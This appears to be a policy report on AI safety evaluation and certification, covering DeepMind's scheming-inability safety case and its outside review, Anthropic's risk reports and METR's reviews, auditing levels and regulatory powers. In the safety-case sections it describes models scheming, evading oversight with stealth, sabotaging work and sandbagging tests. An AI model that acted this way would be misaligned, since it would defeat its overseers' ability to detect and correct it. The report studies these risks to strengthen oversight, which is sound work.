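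Government testers don't normally have access to a developer's private records of user conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 64% of the time the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. AISI or CAISI could do this without a developer's records, but recent private data would give them better forecasts, so they have reason to ask for it in access agreements.

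Simulated deployment mostly covers what ordinary users have already done. It can't predict an attacker's new method or the effects of a feature that no earlier model had. It can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. To rule out such a failure, a developer has to combine its tests with other kinds of evidence, as a safety case is meant to do.

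## Safety cases and their outside review: Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published safety cases, or similar arguments, about their own models, and outside reviewers have found serious gaps in both.

### Where safety cases come from

Britain's nuclear industry was an early user of safety cases. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament required nuclear operators to hold licences, and licence holders must now produce safety cases for their sites. The offshore oil industry followed after the North Sea platform Piper Alpha exploded in July 1988 and 167 people died. The night crew had started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A government inspector had visited the platform a few weeks earlier and found little wrong.

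Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator explain in writing what could go wrong on its own platform and why its precautions were adequate. Regulations introduced in 1992 made this compulsory, and an operator could not run a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case. This shifted the burden of proof from the inspector, who used to have to find a fault, to the operator, who now had to give good reasons to think the platform was safe.

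A safety case makes a central claim about the level of risk a system poses in a particular use. It supports the claim with evidence, such as test results and maintenance records, and with an argument for why that evidence is enough. The argument always relies on assumptions, for example that staff will follow a procedure. Safety engineers call anything that would invalidate the argument, if true, a "defeater". A good case lists the defeaters its writers could think of and answers them.

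### From one test result to a claim about a product

Suppose testers posing as fraudsters try 3,000 times to make a bank's AI assistant reveal another customer's account details, and fail every time. If the attempts were independent, the assistant's failure rate on attempts like these is probably below 0.1%. The bank wants to make a more useful claim, that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts by real fraudsters will succeed over the next year. To support that claim, it needs at least five more premises.

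| Extra premise | Evidence for it | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The testers noticed every leak | A second team checks a sample of the conversations | The assistant leaked details in a form the testers didn't recognise |
| Real fraudsters will attack in similar ways | Records of past fraud, and a long search by skilled attackers | A new trick spreads online |
| The assistant behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | A comparison of test conversations with real ones | The assistant recognised the invented customers as fake |
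| The bank's website runs the tested version | A record of the exact model, filters and settings | An engineer switched off a filter to speed up replies |
| The bank will retest after any change | Change records, and a manager with the power to block an update | The supplier updates the model without telling the bank |

If the bank is 90% sure of each premise, and its doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. If one fails, the claim might still be true, but the 3,000 clean tests would no longer be a good reason to believe it. Finding that the testers had used an old version would be a defeater of this kind. A worse defeater, such as a hundred leaks on the live website, would be direct evidence that the claim is false.

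The bank also has to decide whether one in 1,000 is good enough. If fraudsters try 20 times a day, they make 7,300 attempts a year, and about seven customers could have their details stolen even if the bank's claim is correct.

### DeepMind's argument that a model can't scheme

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, lacked the ability to cause severe harm even if it had such aims. They didn't try to prove that it had no such aims, which would have been much harder.

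Their argument starts from the theory that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans, which the researchers call stealth, and to have at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind supported the theory with published work and its own analysis of how a model might sabotage code, research or company decisions. It then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks meant to stand in for real scheming, and concluded that the model lacked at least one of the two abilities. If the theory is right, this means the model could not cause severe harm through misalignment.

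*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes the outside review. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They came from the non-profit SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI evaluation and governance, though some members had never worked on a safety case. They relied on published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

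The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Members first read the case separately, so that they would not all adopt the same view. They then worked out independently how an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm, checked every step of DeepMind's reasoning, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case. They set out to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case naturally want to show that it is safe, and the team wanted to offset that bias.

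### Which parts held

The reviewers thought DeepMind had been unusually open about the structure of its argument and some of its weak points, and they praised its tests and its decision to release them. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently show the stealth of a human expert on DeepMind's tasks and did not reliably show the particular kinds of situational awareness DeepMind tested. But they found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, that the model would also lack these abilities in real use.

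Two members graded the evidence by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise a useful discipline, although its outputs were "not directly useful". They did not publish numerical estimates because they considered the inputs too subjective.

The theory about harm fared worst in the review. It assumes that human employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and DeepMind inferred from this that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little support for this beyond a short analogy, and they offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million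 orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss is a weak counterexample because it is less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the financial threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample. It was an accident, and DeepMind's text mostly concerns deliberate scheming, but a saboteur could cause the same damage with a change that looks like an honest mistake. The example shows that a model with access to the right system might need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed, though it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done this.

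The case was also vague about what it covered. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or say whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run Search, Android and Gmail. DeepMind did not describe what tools the model could use or who would monitor it. The reviewers could not judge whether the evidence was strong enough without knowing how much damage a failure could do.

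The reviewers also object that DeepMind had no proof that its models had not sandbagged, meaning deliberately done badly on the tests. A model has to recognise a test to fail it on purpose, so sandbagging requires some situational awareness and seems unlikely in a model that really lacks it. But a model with enough of both abilities could fail the tests and look incapable, so the tests are least reliable for the models most capable in these areas.

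Some of the complaints are less serious. The reviewers count DeepMind's either-or reasoning as a breach of the notation they were checking against, but an either-or argument can be sound. They also held the case to the standard for a decision to deploy a model, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. The document that Google published with Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, while DeepMind's safety framework calls this approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was mainly a research exercise, the gaps are much more forgivable. The reviewers attribute them to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind.

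### Why testing the product is not enough

According to one of the three counter-cases, product evidence, such as a test of the model, can't by itself justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. The developer also needs evidence about its own processes and organisation. Barrett and colleagues say this is established practice in aviation, car making, nuclear power and medical devices.

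Piper Alpha illustrates the problem. A test of the pump with its valve in place would not have revealed that one shift might fail to tell the next that the valve was missing. Equivalent failures in AI include unrecorded changes to settings and unread alarms. Two examples are the configuration problem that kept AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards and the lack of monitoring in AISI's own cyber tests of July 2026.

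Control of later versions matters because developers change their models often. DeepMind limited its case to the model and its immediate successors over about four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. The reviewers note that the company was meanwhile trying to improve planning and awareness of context because customers want them, and that both are components of the abilities DeepMind argues the model lacks. They recommend that developers state in advance what would invalidate a safety case, such as a jump in test scores, a new tool or a wider group of users.

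Competent staff matter because most arguments of this kind rely on someone noticing problems. The reviewers observe that people who supervise AI systems get tired of alarms, trust the systems too much and can't read everything they produce. Evidence of competence might include recorded results from drills in which staff have to catch planted sabotage.

Organisational commitments are promises about what the developer will do when safety conflicts with a launch date. A commitment is worth more if a named person can stop a release, and more still if records show that someone with that power has used it.

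DeepMind's inability argument still depends on the organisation, because DeepMind's own theory assumes that ordinary oversight works. A model that nobody watches has no need of stealth. An inability argument could avoid this dependence if the model were sufficiently weak, since it hardly matters who is watching a model that can't cause severe harm.

Outsiders can examine organisations as well as models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, assessed the risk that the company's models would sabotage its work or otherwise act against its wishes, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and interviews with staff. METR's questions helped Anthropic notice a problem that a test of the model could easily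 have missed: its staff had misunderstood one another about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

A company can write excellent procedures and ignore them, so organisational evidence supplements tests of the product but can't replace them.

### Anthropic's case and METR's verdict

Anthropic's later reports are longer and cover more kinds of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, and works much like a safety case. Anthropic makes eight claims, which fall into four groups:

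- The models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly.
- Serious misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour, and milder or occasional misalignment should do little harm.
- Safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.
- Anthropic has considered the important threats, including the chance that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned.

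Anthropic acknowledges several possible defeaters. The models might have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and those abilities might grow suddenly in larger models. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment and included the result, although a model's opinion of an argument for its own safety is not independent evidence.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic called this risk "very low" in February and raised its rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The change counts against Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company concedes awkward points without changing its conclusions. But the change is small, and without numbers it is hard to tell how much Anthropic thinks the risk grew.

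METR gave its verdict on the misalignment section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

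METR relied mostly on the first of the four groups, so the safety of these models depends largely on what they can't yet do. Anthropic is working to make its next models more capable. Unless the second and third groups become more convincing in the meantime, the same report about a more capable model would deserve a worse verdict.

METR describes the review as "relatively lightweight". METR read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. That is reassuring about this review, but a company with a veto could still suppress a harsher one.

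### Right conclusion, inadequate grounds

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. A bad argument for a claim isn't evidence against the claim, and the reviewer may have other reasons to believe it.

In May 2026, METR had also agreed with a conclusion of Anthropic's while criticizing the evidence for it, and its grounds for agreeing were easier to inspect. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would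 probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

The distinction matters because a conclusion with weak grounds may stop being true without anyone noticing. A report of low risk, like a clean test result, is reassuring only if its methods would probably have detected a high risk. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would have done so is therefore more serious than a complaint about presentation.

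METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports share this pattern:

| Review | What METR examined | View of the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The February report and some non-public material | Very low | The evidence does not establish the conclusion |
| October, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Low, as a best guess | The report can't confidently rule out misalignment |
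| November, on automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Low | Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold |

In May METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself. Anthropic's early-warning threshold in August was twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up, and the company judged that it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

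Readers can't fully check METR's side of this dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers state that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The public can then see which parts of the argument depend on trust, but still can't tell whether that trust is deserved.

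### Bias and paperwork

Critics of safety cases fear that a company trying to show that its product is safe will find reasons to think so. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as a formality.

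AI developers have similar temptations. They write their safety cases under commercial pressure, about products in which they have invested heavily. If several models have done no great harm, they may expect the same of the next. A long document can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

Supporters reply that a written case exposes its assumptions to people who don't share them. The DeepMind review supports this. The team noticed some of the gaps on a first reading, and members with experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. The reviewers could challenge the premise about human employees only because DeepMind had published it. A company that released only its test scores might rely on the same premise without anyone noticing.

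The reply is convincing that outside review exposes weaknesses, but the developer still has to fix them. Barrett and colleagues don't report that DeepMind changed anything in response. Their review took four person-months and appeared almost a year after the safety case, which by then had passed its own four-month limit. METR's reviews came sooner and had some effect. Anthropic planned to revise its February report after the May review, though revising a report doesn't by itself make the models safer.

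The Nimrod also had an outside adviser, so adding a reviewer isn't enough to solve the problem. The reviewer has to look for reasons the system might be dangerous, as Barrett's team did, and someone has to be able to act on the findings. Neither Barrett's team nor METR could do that. An offshore operator can't run its platform if the regulator rejects its safety case. But DeepMind and Anthropic could keep using their models whatever the reviewers concluded, and they didn't need a public authority to accept their safety cases first.

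## What certifying an AI system would require

An offshore regulator has written requirements, trained inspectors and the legal power to reject a safety case. No public body has all three for frontier AI, and no government certifies frontier models.

Test results would give a certifier only part of what it needs. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee was not writing specifically about certification, but the gaps closely match the requirements for a certificate.

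| A certificate needs | What Britain lacks, according to the committee |
|---|---|
| A defined level of acceptable risk | Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| A standard to assess against | Evidence of safety before release |
| A competent and independent assessor | Legal powers of access to models; independent verification of safety claims |
| Power to refuse | Powers to restrict or halt deployment; sufficient controls on internal use, training and containment; sufficient safeguards for irreversible release |
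| Control of later versions | Not among the ten gaps |
| Monitoring after release | Mandatory incident reporting; sufficient protection for whistleblowers |
| Liability | Adequate liability and redress |

### How much risk is acceptable

Aircraft designers have to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is likely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no equivalent numerical standard, and developers have mostly declined to propose one.

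In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Safety frameworks are the policies in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. SaferAI also took part in the review of DeepMind's safety case.

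None of the 12 companies stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless it also did enormous economic damage.

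The missing probability matters because small risks add up across models and years. Suppose a government accepted a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a given model would cause a disaster. With 50 models in use and independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.5% a year, and about 9.5% over 20 years. Many people who would accept a one-in-10,000 risk would reject a 9.5% risk. A government could instead set a limit for all models together, but it would have to divide that limit among competing companies.

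Some frameworks also measure risk against what competitors do. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. This reasoning holds for a single company, but if every company followed it, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. That is a good reason for a public authority to set the limit.

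### What the standard would have to cover

Stelling and colleagues found that "assurance processes" were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk. They use the term more narrowly than safety engineers usually do, to mean measures against loss of control. These measures should provide positive evidence that a model is safe when security and misuse safeguards aren't enough. The median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, with 30%, mainly because it had at least described what such measures should achieve. Most of the other companies described research they hoped to do.

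No company set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A certifier could hardly have failed a model under these frameworks, because they seldom included criteria for failure.

The scores are limited because the researchers graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The grading also involved judgement, and the frameworks date from 2025, before Anthropic's long risk reports of 2026. But a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor had already done.

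Two laws nevertheless rely on these frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. The weakness of California's approach is that a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

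AI companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. An auditor checks that the company has procedures for assessing risks and assigns people to carry them out. The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company could hold a valid certificate while selling a model that most people would consider too risky. Buyers who see the word "certified" may not realise that it refers to the company's management and not to the safety of the model.

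### Who could do the assessing

A certifier would need both legal access and independent verification, which *Guardrails for growth* treats as separate gaps. It would also have to examine the company, whereas AISI's testers, who are some of the best in the world, mostly examine models and safeguards.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by the non-profit AVERI, grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough estimates, and the forecasts in the last column date from January 2026.

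| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; safety cases; past incidents; staff in several departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
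| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At the lowest level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, an auditor who had repeated some of the company's own tests could confirm that the company followed its release procedure. Neither conclusion means the model is safe. Both levels also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, a strong assumption when billions of dollars may depend on the result.

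The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI went deeper than AAL-1 on biological safeguards, but the public accounts do not mention any examination of how OpenAI makes decisions. METR has examined Anthropic more closely as an organisation, though some of its reviews relied mainly on what the company had written.

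The leading developers could easily afford even the highest level. Finding enough qualified people would be harder, and the British government is trying to develop the profession. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance is meant to professionalise the market and includes an £11 million innovation fund. The government estimated that the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them.

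This plan would certify the assessors but not the AI systems. Starting with the assessors is sensible, because a certificate is worth little if nobody has checked the firm that issued it. But assessors who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient, as the old audit system in Gujarat showed.

Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 address this problem. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that each company would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. If an outside body makes the assignments, this resembles the random assignment that worked in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further on payment by requiring someone other than the company to pay at AAL-3. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an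 assessor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation meets all seven requirements in some form, but regulators still certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

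The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf because it has too few specialists to examine every part of an aircraft, and the maker's engineers know the design best. But Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't learn of this until after the first crash. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Airline pilots therefore flew the aircraft with manuals that did not mention MCAS.

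The people who did this work for the FAA were Boeing employees. In its 2020 report on the crashes, the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure. The committee also published an FAA analysis, made after the first crash, in which the agency estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months after the analysis.

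Frontier AI developers do an even larger share of the assessing than Boeing did. Anthropic wrote its own risk report, chose most of the evidence in it and decided what the public could see. CAISI is so small that an American certification scheme starting now would have to rely on developers' employees much as the FAA relied on Boeing's. Like Boeing's engineers, the developers' engineers know their own product best and have launch dates to meet.

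The case also supports certification, because regulators had a certificate to suspend. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Congress then required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work. An AI certification scheme could include both rules from the start rather than adding them after an accident.

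### The power to refuse

The European Union has gone furthest towards this power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

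But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a general-purpose model. This is closer to the American system for cars, in which the government checks them after sale, than to the European system of approval before sale. It avoids delaying harmless models, but it works badly for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A certifier would therefore have to be stricter with those models before release, and assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

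Britain has no comparable power. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". For example, AISI expected further jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released it. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It recommends several kinds of law, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

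In the United States, Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, joined other organisations in a September letter asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by government (ARI, 2026). FAR.AI, a testing organisation that signed the letter, might gain work from such a law, but it has also seen first-hand how developers respond to findings.

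Leading AI companies disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared their summer 2026 proposals. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while Anthropic's plan, which borrows from aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against overly broad regulatory power. The Institute for Security and Technology cautions that most of what OpenAI's regime would need, including thresholds and institutions to do the assessments, doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would largely have to build it.

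### Amodei's plan and regulatory capture

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond the June proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

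Regulators usually certify a product just before it goes on sale, which could be too late if a model does damage inside the company before then. The wait and the power over training address this problem, so on this point the plan is better designed than a simple copy of aircraft certification.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Rules that require a large compliance department can protect the companies that already have one. For example, a $1 million audit is a minor expense for Anthropic but might ruin a company with 20 employees.

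Critics who favour regulation distrust the plan's author for a related reason. Karpf (2026), responding in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to Amodei's earlier essay from September, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei (2026) had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture.

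Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine its plan closely, but it doesn't make the plan wrong. Some details suggest the motive isn't purely selfish, because evaluators inside the company and a government veto would constrain Anthropic too. The risk of regulatory capture depends mostly on who writes the thresholds and which companies have to meet them. A law could leave the thresholds to a public body and exempt small developers whose models are far from dangerous. Having no law also favours the leading companies, because they then write their own rules.

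### After approval

AI developers change their products far more often than car makers do, yet none of the Commons committee's ten gaps is specifically about updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit conclusion list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Auditors at AAL-2 would also check that customers get the same model the auditors examined.

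Developers' commitments to retest their models were uneven in 2025. Anthropic was the only company in the SaferAI study to specify evaluation intervals in terms of both time and growth in computing power. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on evaluation frequency. Nine scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release, which testing before release cannot replace.

A certifier would also need to hear about accidents. The EU already requires incident reports for the most capable models, and Anthropic's June proposals would give American developers 15 days to report serious security incidents. Britain has no such rule for AI developers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that ministers would consider how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Near misses are especially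 useful because they are more common than disasters. A certifier could have learned a great deal from Mythos 5's failed attacks in July, which were near misses.

Liability is the least settled of the seven requirements. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that British law gives AI developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital that buys an AI product may then have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor fix. New EU rules treat software as a product, which makes its maker liable for defects, and apply to products that companies start selling after 9 December 2026. Neither these rules nor a limit on British developers' freedom to pass on liability would settle what an assessor owes to people who relied on a carelessly issued certificate. If the assessor owes them nothing,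 its main incentive to be careful is its reputation.

### The case against certifying now

AISI has long maintained that the science was too immature for its evaluations to serve as certification. On 29 November 2026 its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave a blunter warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence that these techniques will be good enough for much stronger models.

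Burnham read out other passages the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham responded with four principles, including independent verification, possibly by experts based inside the companies.

If the directors are right, a safety certificate for a much more capable model would be an officially endorsed guess, and it could do harm by reassuring customers. If certification cut the rate of serious failures per use by 40% but led customers to use the model twice as much, the total number of serious failures would rise by 20%. A voluntary test report that makes no promise of safety is less likely to have this effect.

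Certification would also cause delays. If certifying a model took four months and its developer replaced it after six, a model released before certification would be certified for only two months. If developers had to wait for approval before releasing a model, everyone would get each improvement four months late, including people who use AI to find and fix security flaws. Standards can also become outdated. A standard might require tests for chatbots when the danger comes from agents that work for days, and developers would focus on passing those tests.

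General-purpose models also have no single use to certify. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. A medical regulator can judge an AI tool that reads X-rays far more easily than anyone can judge a model that also writes code and gives legal advice. But regulating at the point of use misses harms that occur outside any regulated activity, such as a criminal using a model to help with a cyberattack.

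Supporters of certification have reasonable answers to the complaints about speed. A certifier can examine things that change slowly, such as a company's procedures and monitoring, once a year, and test only what has changed in each new model. It can approve a model for vetted security professionals before it approves public access. A standard can also specify a result, such as the hours of expert effort needed to break a safeguard, and let the assessor choose the attacks. Developers would find such a test harder to train for than a fixed list of questions.

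The risk of false confidence is harder to address, but a certifier could begin with claims that current methods can support. It could certify that the company sells the version that outsiders tested, that its monitoring works in drills, and that it repairs reported flaws within a set time. Each of these claims addresses a kind of failure that has already happened. The certificate would have to state plainly that it does not cover whether a model might deceive its developers, though some buyers would ignore that statement.

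Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when an assessor can't tell whether a model is safe. Under voluntary testing, the developer may release it anyway, and the public bears the risk. A certifier that requires positive evidence of safety would have to refuse to certify it, which could amount to a ban on the most capable models until the science improves. People who think the danger is remote will find this absurdly strict, while those who share the AISI directors' worry may consider it the main advantage of certification. If a government sets up a certifier without deciding this question, it will leave the decision to officials facing a launch date, as the FAA's officials were.

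### Four documents compared

The table uses the seven questions that identify a safety claim to show how far current documents are from a certificate. The examples are AISI's tests of GPT-5.6, Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment and METR's October review of that report. The last column describes a certificate of a kind that nobody issues yet.

| Question | Government test report | Developer's risk report | Outside review | Certificate |
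|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exact claim does it make? | Testers found universal jailbreaks in every round | The risk from misalignment is low | The risk is probably low, but the report can't confidently rule out misalignment | Risk in a stated use is below a stated limit |
| For which version and use? | The versions AISI received; cyber misuse | Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor | The models in Anthropic's report | A named version, with its filters and settings, in a named use |
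| Against what threshold? | None | Anthropic's own ratings, without numbers | None; METR judged whether the evidence supported the rating | A published limit set by a public authority |
| On what evidence? | Red-teaming with a detailed view of the safeguards | Company tests, monitoring and argument | Mainly the internal version of the report | Tests, a safety case, inspection of the company and incident records |
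| Checked by whom? | AISI, though OpenAI published the results | Anthropic, then METR | METR, though Anthropic could redact or veto the review | An accredited assessor that the developer didn't choose |
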